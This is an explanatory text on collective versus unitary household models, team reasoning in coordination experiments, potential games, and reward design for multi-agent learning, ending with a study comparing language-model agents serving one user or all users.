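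The surveys didn't record which partner consumed the private goods, so the researchers estimated this from the spending of single people. For example, they initially assigned five sixths of a couple's alcohol to the man. For most couples, the data could not distinguish the two models. The spending of a few couples fitted only one model, but with eight observations per couple, the tests often had little power to detect even random spending.

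*An Afriat theorem for the collective model of household consumption* shows that, within the collective model, no finite number of observations of a couple can reveal whether one partner's consumption benefits or harms the other. We saw the same limitation in the stag hunt, where an observer couldn't learn the nonstrategic terms.

### Britain pays child benefit to mothers

To test income pooling directly, economists need a change in who receives the money. Comparing couples in which the wife earns more with couples in which she earns less could mislead, because the two groups may also have different tastes.

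Britain made such a change in the late 1970s. Before 1977, a tax allowance for children typically raised the father's take-home pay. The government phased it out and by 1979 had replaced it with a tax-free cash payment to the mother. Hansard (1976), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that ministers at first kept the allowance because losing it would have wiped out many workers' pay rises. The timing therefore depended on pay policy, not on how couples spent their money.

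Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) compared family spending before and after the reform. They looked at clothing because survey records list men's, women's and children's clothes separately. If couples pooled their income, moving the payment from one parent to the other should not have affected what they bought. Instead, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's.

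Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, calculated that the transfer amounted to about 6% of average household spending. Ward-Batts (2008), in *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, studied the same reform with data on individual households and a wider range of goods. Her estimates imply that the reform raised spending on women's clothing by about 22% and cut spending on men's clothing by about 43%. Families also spent a larger share of their income on toys and children's pocket money, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff.

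The original study had no control group, so something other than the reform might have changed what families bought. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that spending on women's clothing relative to men's also rose among childless couples, whom the reform did not affect. She concluded that the evidence ruled out neither pooling nor bargaining. Ward-Batts, however, found no similar shifts among childless married couples in the goods she studied, and she rejected pooling.

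The experiment is good evidence against the simplest unitary model, but even with a childless control group, it can't show that the change of recipient alone was responsible. The reform also changed the form of the payment, and a couple with a common purse might treat cash labelled for children differently from a lower tax bill.

### A second reform

If mothers' control of money raises spending on women's and children's clothing, a similar reform should raise it too. In 2003, Britain replaced a tax credit that was usually paid with the father's wages. Much of the new support went to the children's main carer, who was the mother in 87% of couples. For a two-child family, this part was worth about 8% of household spending.

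Fisher compared 1,257 low-income couples with 2,500 middle-income couples, whom the reform affected less. He found no statistically significant effect on how much couples spent on men's or women's clothing. Spending on gambling fell by about 34%, and spending on toys and musical instruments rose. Spending on home improvements also rose sharply, though from only £1.31 a week. Among the couples the reform affected most, spending on holidays fell.

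These shifts again count against pooling, but they don't confirm the earlier prediction about clothing. Fisher suggests that clothing had become less contentious because it was cheaper. It made up about 12% of household spending in the 1970s study but 5% in his. He also proposes that a father who thinks the couple may separate would prefer a holiday now to improvements in a home he may have to leave. Fisher stated this conjecture about holidays and homes before testing it, but he offered the explanation for clothing after seeing the result.

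Evidence from other countries is mixed. Fisher cites a study from Brazil that found income pooling. He also cites studies from South Africa, Ivory Coast and Mexico in which children benefited when women's bargaining position improved. *Gender-Targeted Transfers and Women’s Consumption* (Bargain and Colacce, 2025) found that a benefit in Uruguay increased women's share of household resources in rural areas, but not children's share. Children still gained from the extra income, as the whole family did.

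Women's share of household resources in Britain relative to men's rose by 12–13 percentage points between 1978 and 2019, to roughly parity, according to *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025). The estimate relies on an assumption that people's preferences are similar in certain ways, because the surveys record spending by household rather than by person. The rise could reflect a growing weight on women's utility in the collective model, or a change in the household's single utility function in the unitary model.

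## People in coordination experiments

Researchers have to estimate the payoffs of firms and households, but in a laboratory they can set the payoffs, and can even pay two players equal amounts in every outcome. Individual rewards and a team reward are then identical, at least in money. This leaves open whether each player asks "what should I do?" or "what should we do?"

### The Hi-Lo game

In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose high or low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and 0 otherwise. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) gives the example of a footballer who can pass left or right and a teammate who has to guess which way to run. They have a better chance of scoring on one side than the other, but no chance if they choose different sides.

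If a player thinks the partner will choose high with probability q, high has an expected payoff of 2q and low has an expected payoff of 1 − q. High is the best response if q is above 1/3, and low is the best response if q is below 1/3. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players choose high and another in which both choose low.

Nearly everyone chooses high, but best-response reasoning doesn't explain why. Each player has a reason to choose high only if the other is likely to. Concern for the partner doesn't explain the choice either, because the two payoffs are always equal. A player who gives 60% of the weight to their own payoff and 40% to their partner's still values the outcomes at 2, 1 and 0.

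One explanation is team reasoning, a theory associated mainly with the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden. A team reasoner looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group, then does their own part in it. In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner chooses high without needing to guess what their partner will do.

Players with the same reward don't necessarily reason as a team, so they can still get stuck choosing low. If both reason as a team and one combination of actions is better than all the others, they choose it, as a single controller would. If two combinations tie for best, a controller can pick either, but separate players might each act on a different one.

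Hi-Lo is a poor test of team reasoning because a player who expected the partner to toss a coin would also choose high, which has an expected payoff of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for low.

### When the team option is not an equilibrium

Colman and colleagues therefore used games with only one equilibrium and a different outcome that pays both players more. They recruited 81 people, mostly students, and paid them in cash for one randomly chosen decision in each of two experiments.

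In the first experiment, participants read four short stories and, for each one, chose one of five ways to assign money to themselves and an anonymous partner. They received what they had assigned to themselves plus what their partner had assigned to them. In a story about collecting for charity, option C assigned £5 to the participant and £6 to the partner, and option D assigned £6 and £4. D paid a participant the most whatever the partner chose, so the only equilibrium was for both to choose D. Each player then received £10, but would have received £11 if both had chosen C.

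The money from the partner is a nonstrategic term, so one potential is the sum of what the two players assign to themselves, which is 12 if both choose D and 10 if both choose C. A team with the reward P would choose D, as would two players who each wanted the most money for themselves, but a team that maximised the total payoff would choose C.

| Story | C (self, partner) | D (self, partner) | Chose C | Chose D | C is better than D if £1 for the partner is worth more than |
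|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | £5, £6 | £6, £4 | 59% | 35% | 50p |
| Campaign against a crop trial | £4, £6 | £6, £3 | 49% | 36% | 67p |
| Prize draw | £5, £6 | £6, £2 | 23% | 54% | 25p |
| Online poker | £4, £5 | £5, £2 | 22% | 59% | 33p |

The researchers wrote the charity and campaign stories to encourage people to think as a group, and the other two to encourage them to think as individuals. Participants kept the money in all four. In the campaign story, C's lead over D was not statistically significant.

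A person can choose C without reasoning as a team. In the charity story, they only need to value a pound for the partner at more than 50p. But if people had a fixed concern for their partners, they should have chosen C most often in the prize draw and the poker game, where it required the least concern, and they chose it least often there. Either the weight people gave to the partner's money or their way of reasoning changed with the story.

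The second experiment followed immediately, with the same participants and five games that had no story. In each game, the players had three options. Game 1 paid each player the following amounts, in pounds:

| Own choice | Partner chooses C | Partner chooses D | Partner chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The only equilibrium is for both to choose E. Each would get more if both chose C, but a player who expects the partner to choose C can get £9 by choosing D. The other four games also had E as the equilibrium and C as the team option.

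| Game | Chose C (team option) | Chose D | Chose E (equilibrium) | Best choice against a partner who picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

In every game, more than half the participants chose C, although its lead over E was not statistically significant in Games 2 and 5. In Game 5, E paid more than the other options whatever the partner did, just as defecting does in a prisoner's dilemma.

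Between 76% and 88% of those who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. These people could have expected to gain £1 by choosing something else, which would have cost their partner £2 or £3. Their choice is strong evidence against the hypothesis that they wanted only to make the most money for themselves. It is weaker evidence for team reasoning, because individuals who expected C and valued a pound for their partner at more than 50p for themselves would also have chosen C.

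The last column of the table suggests what the other participants were doing. In *Team Reasoning*, Karpus and Gold (2016) mention a mixture, proposed by Sugden in 2008, in which 50% of people reason as a team, 40% respond as well as they can to a partner who picks at random, and 10% pick at random. This mixture implies that about 53% of people choose C in Games 1, 2 and 5, and 93% in Game 4. The match is close, but Sugden offered the proportions to explain results that were already known.

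### A test against responding to random play

Expecting random play can also explain why people coordinate in Hi-Lo. To distinguish this explanation from team reasoning, Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, had pairs of players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. Both players won that amount if their numbers matched and lost the larger number if they didn't.

The pair does best when both choose 10. If the partner picks at random, however, 10 is the worst choice, with an average loss of 8, and 2 and 3 are the best, with an average loss of 5.2. Because the two players always win or lose the same amount, concern for the partner makes no difference.

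Of the 44 participants, 64% chose 10 and only 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer chose at random on the partner's behalf, only 14% of the same participants chose 10, so they had evidently not been treating human partners as if they chose at random.

The number 10 might simply have stood out, so Bardsley and Ule ran three more versions in which the players had to do some arithmetic to find the best number. In one version, matching on a prime number paid its full value and matching on any other number paid half its value, so the best choice was 7. About half the players chose the best number in each version.

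Thirty-five participants chose differently when a computer was certain to pick the best number for the partner than they had with a human partner. Of these, 26 had chosen a lower number with the human, so a few people may have been guarding against a partner who would get the arithmetic wrong.

These results are evidence against the idea that players respond to random play, but they don't rule out individual reasoning in general. If a player expects the partner to choose 10, 10 is also the best response, and team reasoning gives the player a reason to expect that choice.

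Other experiments have given mixed results. Karpus and Gold describe one by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, in which two players each picked one of three slices of a pie and received money only if they picked the same slice. When two slices paid each player 10 and the third paid 11, 96% picked the third. When the third paid 9, only 18% did. The researchers had expected team reasoners to pick the third slice in both cases, because players who aim for 10 have only an even chance of picking the same slice. Their prediction matched the most common choice in 7 of 11 games.

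Karpus and Gold point out that a different account of the team's goal would explain 10 of the 11. In this account, the team first looks for the outcomes with the greatest mutual benefit, and considers ease of coordination only if several are equally good. But this account fits the results only after the fact, like a potential worked out once the choices are known. Karpus and Gold also note that any such experiment tests three assumptions together: that people sometimes reason as a team, that the situation prompts them to, and that the researchers have correctly identified the team's goal.

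### Is team reasoning just a change of payoffs?

When people care about more than their own money, economists often transform the payoffs by replacing amounts of money with numbers that also reflect fairness or concern for others. They then assume that each player maximises their own transformed payoff. Many supporters of team reasoning have argued that no believable transformation could explain what team reasoning explains.

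In 2021 the philosopher Hein Duijf proved this for three common types of transformation. In Hi-Lo, both players always receive the same amount, so a dislike of inequality changes nothing. Weighting the two players' payoffs only multiplies 2, 1 and 0 by a constant. If both players choosing high is still an equilibrium afterwards, so is both choosing low.

The third type assumes that people repay kindness and punish unkindness. If both players choose low, neither can help the other by switching alone, so neither has any unkindness to punish. Both choosing low therefore remains an equilibrium.

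Duijf then constructed a transformation that does select high. In it, a player cares about its own payoff, with weight γ, and about the group action it takes part in, with weight δ:

u = γ × (own payoff) + δ × (best team result still possible given the player's own action).

In Hi-Lo, choosing high leaves open a team result of 2, while choosing low leaves open at most 1. If the partner chooses low, high is worth 2δ and low is worth γ + δ, so the player still chooses high if δ is greater than γ. Duijf also proved that in games where one combination of actions is best for the team, if γ is 0 and δ is positive, doing one's part in that combination is better than any other action, whatever the others do. Players who each maximise this transformed payoff make the same choices as team reasoners.

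Andrew Colman, who had led the 2008 experiments, replied in 2022. He accepted the mathematics but denied that Duijf had turned team reasoning into a change of payoffs. He argued that one can reproduce any theory's predictions by giving each player a payoff of 1 if everyone does what the theory predicts and 0 otherwise. The same method can make a team reward fit any single outcome. In Hi-Lo, these payoffs make choosing high at least as good as choosing low whatever the partner does, but both choosing low remains an equilibrium because neither player would gain by switching alone.

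Colman also argued that if the payoffs 2, 1 and 0 already represent everything the players care about, nothing is left to transform. Changing the numbers produces a different game, and solving that game does not explain what people do in Hi-Lo. His main objection was that Duijf's formula leaves out the change of agent, in which a player moves from working out what "I" should do to working out what "we" should do. The formula also includes the best result for the team, so players would have to work out that result before knowing their own payoffs.

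Duijf's proofs show that several familiar accounts of what people value can't fully explain why people choose high, but that choosing high can't establish that the agent is "we". Colman's reply shows that two different theories can predict the same choices. Duijf suggested that telling such theories apart would require looking beyond behaviour, for example at beliefs and feelings.

Choices can still test a particular version of either theory if its proponent fixes the details first. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Suppose a player with δ = 3γ measures the team's result by the total payoff and expects the partner to cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3γ + 6δ = 21γ and defecting is worth 5γ + 5δ = 20γ, so the player cooperates. If a lone defector's payoff rises to 5.5, defecting is worth 5.5γ + 5.5δ = 22γ,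 so the player defects. A team reasoner with the same goal would still cooperate, because mutual cooperation still has the highest total payoff.

However, if people switched to defecting, a supporter of team reasoning could say that the greater temptation had stopped them from thinking as a team. Bacharach's version of the theory allows for this, since it holds that people are less likely to reason as a team when they could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner.

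### The minimum-effort game

In Hi-Lo, the outcome with the highest potential is also the best one for both players. In the minimum-effort game, each of n players chooses an effort and receives the lowest effort that anyone chose, minus c times their own effort. The outcome with the highest potential and the best outcome for the players can then be at opposite ends of the effort range.

If c is between 0 and 1, any effort level that all the players share is an equilibrium. A player who works harder than the rest pays c per unit and gains nothing. One who works less saves c per unit but loses 1, because the lowest effort falls. A potential is

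P = lowest effort − c × (sum of all efforts).

A player's own payoff equals P plus c times the others' efforts, which the player cannot change. If everyone chooses effort e, P is e(1 − nc) and welfare is ne(1 − c). P therefore increases with effort only if c is below 1/n, but welfare increases whenever c is below 1. When c is between 1/n and 1, P is highest if everyone makes as little effort as possible, while welfare is highest if everyone makes as much as possible.

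In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) had students play this game in pairs. Each student chose any effort from 110 to 170, and payoffs were in cents. They ran three sessions with c = 1/4 and three with c = 3/4. Each session had ten students, who changed partners at random over ten rounds.

At the higher cost, the choice between 110 and 170 is a rescaled stag hunt. An effort of 110 guarantees 27.5. An effort of 170 earns 42.5 if the partner matches it and −17.5 if the partner chooses 110. As in the stag hunt, a player needs to be at least 75% sure that the partner will choose 170 to justify choosing it too. At the lower cost, 25% is enough.

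| Cost c | Effort that maximises P | Effort that maximises welfare | Average effort, last three rounds | Averages of the three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 170 | 170 | 159 | 151, 166, 159 |
| 3/4 | 110 | 170 | 126 | 131, 112, 135 |

Average efforts began near the middle of the range at both costs and then moved apart. The high-cost result contradicts the idea that players act as a team that maximises welfare, or as team reasoners who aim for the outcome best for everyone, since both would choose 170 at either cost. Error-free best responses don't explain the difference, because the equilibria are the same at both costs.

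The results do fit players who make logit errors, which are rarer the more they reduce the player's reward. Goeree and Holt used the last three rounds to estimate how error-prone the students were, and their model then gave average efforts of 154 and 126. The model would give the same averages if each player were rewarded with P instead of their own payoff. The experiment therefore supports using the potential to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted to maximise it.

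Goeree and Holt also used the model, with the same error rate, to predict behaviour in groups of three. It predicted average efforts of 154 at a cost of 1/10 and 129 at a cost of 1/2. Efforts at the higher cost ended close to the prediction, while those at the lower cost rose further than predicted and stayed near the maximum. With a cost of 1/2, P is the same at every common effort for two players, but for three it is highest at the lowest common effort. These predictions could have failed, because the formula for how P depends on the cost and the number of players was fixed in advance.

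An earlier experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil gave more extreme results with groups of 14 to 16. By the last round, 96% of players chose the highest effort when effort was free, and more than three quarters chose the lowest when the cost was 1/2.

### Turning strangers into a team

The students in Goeree and Holt's experiment were strangers who kept changing partners, so they may have had little reason to think of themselves as a team. In *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, Chen and Chen tried to give their 216 participants such a reason. They used the high-cost game, in 50-round sessions of 12 people.

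In some sessions, the researchers randomly divided the participants into a red group and a green group. Members of each group then chatted online to work out whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted two pictures. In all three sessions where people had chatted and then played only with their own group, efforts moved towards 170. In control sessions without groups, efforts drifted towards 110. The difference averaged 24 points over the whole game. Assigning people to groups without the chat had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

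Chen and Chen explain the change by supposing that a player puts weight α on their partner's payoff and 1 − α on their own. The potential then becomes the lowest effort minus c(1 − α) times the sum of efforts. When the cost c is 3/4, the potential is highest at high effort if α is above 1/3. They expected people to care most about their own group and least about the other group. But participants who played with the other group did not choose significantly lower efforts than those in the control sessions.

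Team reasoning would also explain the higher efforts, if working on the pictures together led people to ask what "we" should do. Or the chat may only have made them more confident in each other. Even a player who cares about nobody else should choose 170 if the partner is likely enough to do so. The participants who played within their own group also met the same five people repeatedly, whereas those in the control sessions had eleven possible partners.

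Varying the cost could help separate these explanations. If α were 0.4, the potential would favour the lowest effort at any cost above about 0.83, but people who reasoned as a team about the total payoff would choose 170 at any cost below 1. An experiment with a cost of 0.9 could distinguish the two, provided the researchers had estimated α at another cost and did not revise it afterwards.

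## Artificial agents with known rewards

Experimenters can control how much money people receive, but not what else those people care about. With artificial agents, a programmer writes the reward function. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to favour actions that have brought more reward. A programmer can train the same agents once with a team reward and once with individual rewards, and check whether their behaviour differs.

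### Rewarding each agent for its contribution

A designer who wants a group of agents to achieve a high group score, G, can give every agent G as its reward. In a large group, however, G changes mostly because of what the other agents do, so each agent has trouble learning whether its own action helped.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, working at NASA, developed an alternative called a difference reward. Each agent receives the group score minus the score the group would have had if that agent had done nothing:

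Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(0ᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Here 0ᵢ means that agent i does nothing. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert call this reward the "wonderful life utility" and allow any fixed action in place of doing nothing.

Each difference reward is G minus the score G(0ᵢ, a₋ᵢ), which depends only on the others' actions. The subtracted score is therefore nonstrategic, so G is an exact potential.

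### Two drones

Two drones each choose to photograph target A, worth 10 points, or target B, worth 6. Each target counts only once, even if both drones photograph it. If drone 1 photographs A and drone 2 photographs B, the group scores 16. Without drone 1 it would have scored 6, so drone 1's difference reward is 10. If both photograph A, the group scores 10 and would still have scored 10 with only one of them, so each drone's difference reward is 0.

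| Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Team reward (to each) | Difference rewards (drone 1, drone 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0, 0 |
| A | B | 16 | 10, 6 |
| B | A | 16 | 6, 10 |
| B | B | 6 | 0, 0 |

If both drones are at A and drone 2 switches to B, its reward rises by 6 under either scheme, from 10 to 16 or from 0 to 6. If both are at B and drone 1 switches to A, its reward rises by 10 under either scheme. A drone that expects its partner to choose A with probability q gains 10 − 16q by choosing A instead of B, so it chooses A if q is below 5/8.

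Other individual rewards would match the group score less closely. Suppose B is worth only 4 and drones at the same target split its points. If both are at A, each gets 5 but would get only 4 by moving to B, so both stay and the group scores 10. With difference rewards, one would move and the group would score 14.

The designer fixed the formula for G before training began, so the formula also gives predictions for new conditions. If B becomes worth 12, a drone retrained with either reward should choose A only if q is below 5/11.

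### The same path through training

Agents that learn gradually might still reach their final behaviour by different routes. Many learn by policy gradient, which means adjusting the policy a little in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Let p and q be the probabilities that drones 1 and 2 choose A. Drone 1's expected reward is

- 10pq + 16p(1 − q) + 16(1 − p)q + 6(1 − p)(1 − q) under the team reward, and
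- 10p(1 − q) + 6(1 − p)q under difference rewards.

In both cases, drone 1's expected reward changes at the rate 10 − 16q as p increases, and drone 2's changes at the rate 10 − 16p as q increases.

This holds for any difference reward in a one-step game. Agent i's expected reward is the expected group score minus the expected value of G(0ᵢ, a₋ᵢ). The agent's own policy does not affect the second term, so the gradient of that term with respect to the policy is zero.

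Learners that compute these gradients exactly therefore follow the same path under either reward, and a complete record of their policies during training would look the same. If drone 1 starts out slightly more likely to choose A, the gap between p and q widens at every step until drone 1 always chooses A and drone 2 always chooses B. If the drones start with equal probabilities, both settle at 5/8, where the group scores only 12.25 on average.

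### What noise can reveal

In practice, agents usually estimate the gradient from samples. In the simplest method, a drone multiplies the reward it has just received by 1/p if it chose A, or by −1/(1 − p) if it chose B. At p = q = 1/2 these multipliers are 2 and −2, and the four outcomes are equally likely. Drone 1's estimates are then as follows:

| Choices (drone 1, drone 2) | Team reward | Difference reward | Team reward minus 12 |
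|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 20 | 0 | −4 |
| A, B | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| B, A | −32 | −12 | −8 |
| B, B | −12 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 644 | 132 | 68 |

All three columns average 2, the exact gradient. But a drone needs about five times as many samples to estimate it equally well with the plain team reward as with the difference reward.

The last column is still a team reward, since both drones receive the same number, but it has the least noise. A baseline is a quantity that a learner subtracts from its reward to reduce noise. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) also describes the score subtracted in a difference reward as a baseline. How noisily two drones learn therefore does not show whether they share a reward.

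A constant baseline helps much less in larger groups. Suppose 100 such pairs work in separate areas, and every drone's reward is the total score minus the average total of 1,200. The variance of drone 1's estimate is then 7,196, because the other 99 pairs add noise unrelated to its choice. With difference rewards, the variance stays at 132.

Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 agents. Each agent controlled a measuring device with a fixed error and decided whether to include it in a set, with the aim of making the errors in the set cancel out. The researchers compared a team reward, the difference reward, and a variant of the difference reward called the "aristocrat utility", which subtracts the average score over the agent's own possible actions. After 200 steps, agents with the aristocrat utility had done best, while those with the team reward struggled to learn.

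These agents chose by a logit rule, under which nonstrategic terms should cancel. The terms didn't cancel because each agent was comparing estimates from different rounds, in which the other agents had acted differently. The equivalence holds for agents who know their expected rewards, but agents still estimating them can behave differently under team rewards than under individual rewards.

A log of the rewards would show which reward each drone received. Without one, an observer who knew the learning rule could still calculate the number that went into a single update. Suppose both drones choose A and the step size is 0.001. A drone with the plain team reward moves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.52, while one with the difference reward stays at 0.5. But a drone that receives the team reward and subtracts what its partner would have scored alone also stays at 0.5. The observer therefore cannot tell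 whether the programmer called the subtraction part of the reward or part of the learning method.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in training pairs of language models. One model, the Thinker, wrote some reasoning, and the other, the Solver, used it to answer a mathematics problem. Under the shared reward, both models' rewards depended on the final answer. Under the alternative, the Thinker's reward depended on how much better the pair did than the Solver did alone.

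With one training method, the alternative raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four base models. On a smaller test, AMC23, it raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points for three of them and lowered it by 12.5 points for the fourth. Li and colleagues proved that subtracting the Solver's score leaves the expected gradient unchanged if that score doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, and that the subtraction reduces noise only if the score is a good enough baseline. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the subtraction, because they also rescaled the rewards, gave the Solver a mixed signal and used extra computation for the alternative.

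### When actions change the next situation

The proof for difference rewards assumed that an agent cannot influence the subtracted score, but over several steps it may be able to. Suppose drone 2 starts broken. In the first round, drone 1 can either photograph B for 6 points or repair drone 2 for 0 points. In the second round, drone 1 recharges, and drone 2, if repaired, photographs A for 10 points.

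Repairing is better for the group, which scores 10 points instead of 6. But suppose the designer computes a difference reward separately for each round. Drone 1 gets 6 for photographing B. If it repairs drone 2 instead, it gets 0 in the first round and 10 − 10 = 0 in the second, because drone 2 would have scored those 10 points even if drone 1 had done nothing in that round. Drone 1 therefore leaves drone 2 broken. Castellini and colleagues argue that round-by-round difference rewards leave the expected gradient unchanged, but in their proof they assume that the subtracted scores don't depend on the agent's current action, which is false here.

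The designer can avoid the problem by comparing whole missions. If drone 1 had done nothing throughout, the group would have scored 0, so repairing earns it 10 and photographing earns it 6. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, aimed for this kind of alignment when designing rewards over many time steps. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another solution, due to Jakob Foerster and colleagues. This solution takes the long-run value of the agent's action and subtracts the average long-run value of the actions it might have taken in the same situation. Repairing still earns 4 more than photographing.

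Situations like this are Markov games. At each step the game is in some state, every agent chooses an action, and the actions and the state determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's value, Vᵢ, is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. A Markov potential game has a function Φ of the agents' policies that satisfies

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

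from every starting state, where πᵢ and πᵢ′ are any two policies for agent i and π₋ᵢ are the policies of the others. This is the definition of an exact potential with policies in place of actions and long-run value in place of payoff.

A Markov game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if every state is a potential game. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. In the first, agent A gets 2 and agent B gets 0, whatever they do. In the second, A gets 0 and B gets 2. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the game changes state if their choices differ.

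The rewards are constant within each state, so any constant function is a potential there. But in the first state A wants to stay, so it tries to match B's choice, while B wants to leave and tries to differ. Their roles are reversed in the second state, so the agents are playing matching pennies over which state comes next. Leonardos and colleagues proved that every Markov potential game has a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. This game has no such equilibrium, so it is not a Markov potential game.

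A repeated prisoner's dilemma can fail in the same way if the agents remember the last round, because that memory is part of the state. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 5, 0 and 1, and value is the discounted average per round. Agent 1 either always cooperates or always defects. Agent 2 either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying agent 1's previous action.

We apply Monderer and Shapley's cycle test, starting with agent 1 cooperating and agent 2 playing tit-for-tat. The changes in value are 2 − 4δ, 1 − δ, −1 and −2, where δ is the discount factor. They sum to −5δ, so an exact potential exists only if δ = 0. Against tit-for-tat, an agent's current action determines its nonstrategic term in the next round.

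Agents with the same total reward can also look like opponents to an observer who sees only the first step. Leonardos and colleagues describe a Markov potential game with a state in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. One step later, each agent receives what the other got, scaled up to offset the discounting, so both end up with the same total.

If the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next, a potential in every state is enough for the whole game to have a potential. The whole game also has a potential if all the agents receive the same reward in every state, regardless of how the states change.

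### Learning in Markov potential games

When an agent changes its policy, its value and Φ change by the same amount, so they have the same gradient with respect to that policy. If every agent follows the gradient of its own value, the group follows the gradient of Φ, and no agent needs access to Φ or the others' rewards.

Leonardos and colleagues used this to prove that independent learners come within ε of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. The number of steps required is at most proportional to 1/ε² with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with sampled gradients, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 4 or 64, respectively.

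As in the stag hunt, the agents need not reach the highest value of the potential. Engineers call an equilibrium among agents with the same reward "person-by-person optimal". Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) note in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* that such an equilibrium may be worse than the team's optimum.

In an experiment by Leonardos and colleagues, eight agents repeatedly chose among four places. Each agent preferred crowded places, and some places gave higher rewards than others. But if more than four agents gathered in one place, the game moved to a "distancing" state in which everyone's reward was much lower. The game stayed in that state until no place held more than two agents. In all ten runs, the agents learned to divide equally between the two best places, and to spread out two to a place in the distancing state.

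Each of the four agents at the second-best place had a reason to stay based on its own reward, because if it moved to the best place, it would be the fifth agent there and would trigger the distancing state. An observer might still think that the four were making a sacrifice for the group.

Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021) extended the guarantees in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*. They proved that the policies themselves converge to an equilibrium under natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each step and is often faster. Here too, separate learners with their own rewards make the same updates as a single learner that maximises Φ.

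*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) reviews faster rates and extensions to constraints and long-run average rewards. Many of these results assume that agents can measure their gradients accurately or hold their policies fixed while they collect data. Etesami's own results cover agents who see the state but only their own costs, and who update after every step without restarting. The bound on the average amount that agents could gain by deviating is the sum of some fixed error terms and a term that shrinks roughly as T^(−2/15), where T is the number of steps. Halving that term takes about 180 times as many steps.

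These results also hold with an approximate potential, whose changes match each agent's changes in value to within an error α. Games in which agents have slightly different versions of a team reward have such a potential. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) extends the approach to agents who see only part of the state.

Agents can learn successfully and independently without a potential, so their success is not evidence that one exists. Etesami describes earlier work in which agents approach approximate equilibria without a potential, provided that each agent has its own state, unaffected by the others' actions. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) also relies on such separate states and does not assume that the rewards have a potential.

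### One agent per user or one for everyone

If individual rewards have a different potential from the score a designer cares about, as in the prisoner's dilemma, serving individuals can produce worse results than serving the group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this in *Worse Together* with language models acting for several users at once. They gave each agent the requests of either one user or all of them, rather than training the models on different rewards.

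The researchers built 77 scenarios in which users competed for something limited, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. In one environment, the users were 4 to 16 researchers who shared a budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one of its scenarios, four users had a budget of 100 million tokens for 92 jobs that needed 288 million in total. In the other environments, users competed for time to test and merge code before a deadline, for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, or over the details of a group order or booking.

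Either a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives the results for two Claude models.

| Environment and score | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs, % of the maximum | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Code merging: value of merged code, % of the best plan | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
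| | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic: % of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth environment, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the separate agents. In the token environment, separate agents without messages achieved only 7% and 2% of the maximum.

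An agent that spends tokens on its own user's minor jobs leaves fewer for other users' more important jobs. A difference reward based on the total value of finished jobs would subtract the value lost on those jobs, but an instruction to serve one user leaves that loss out.

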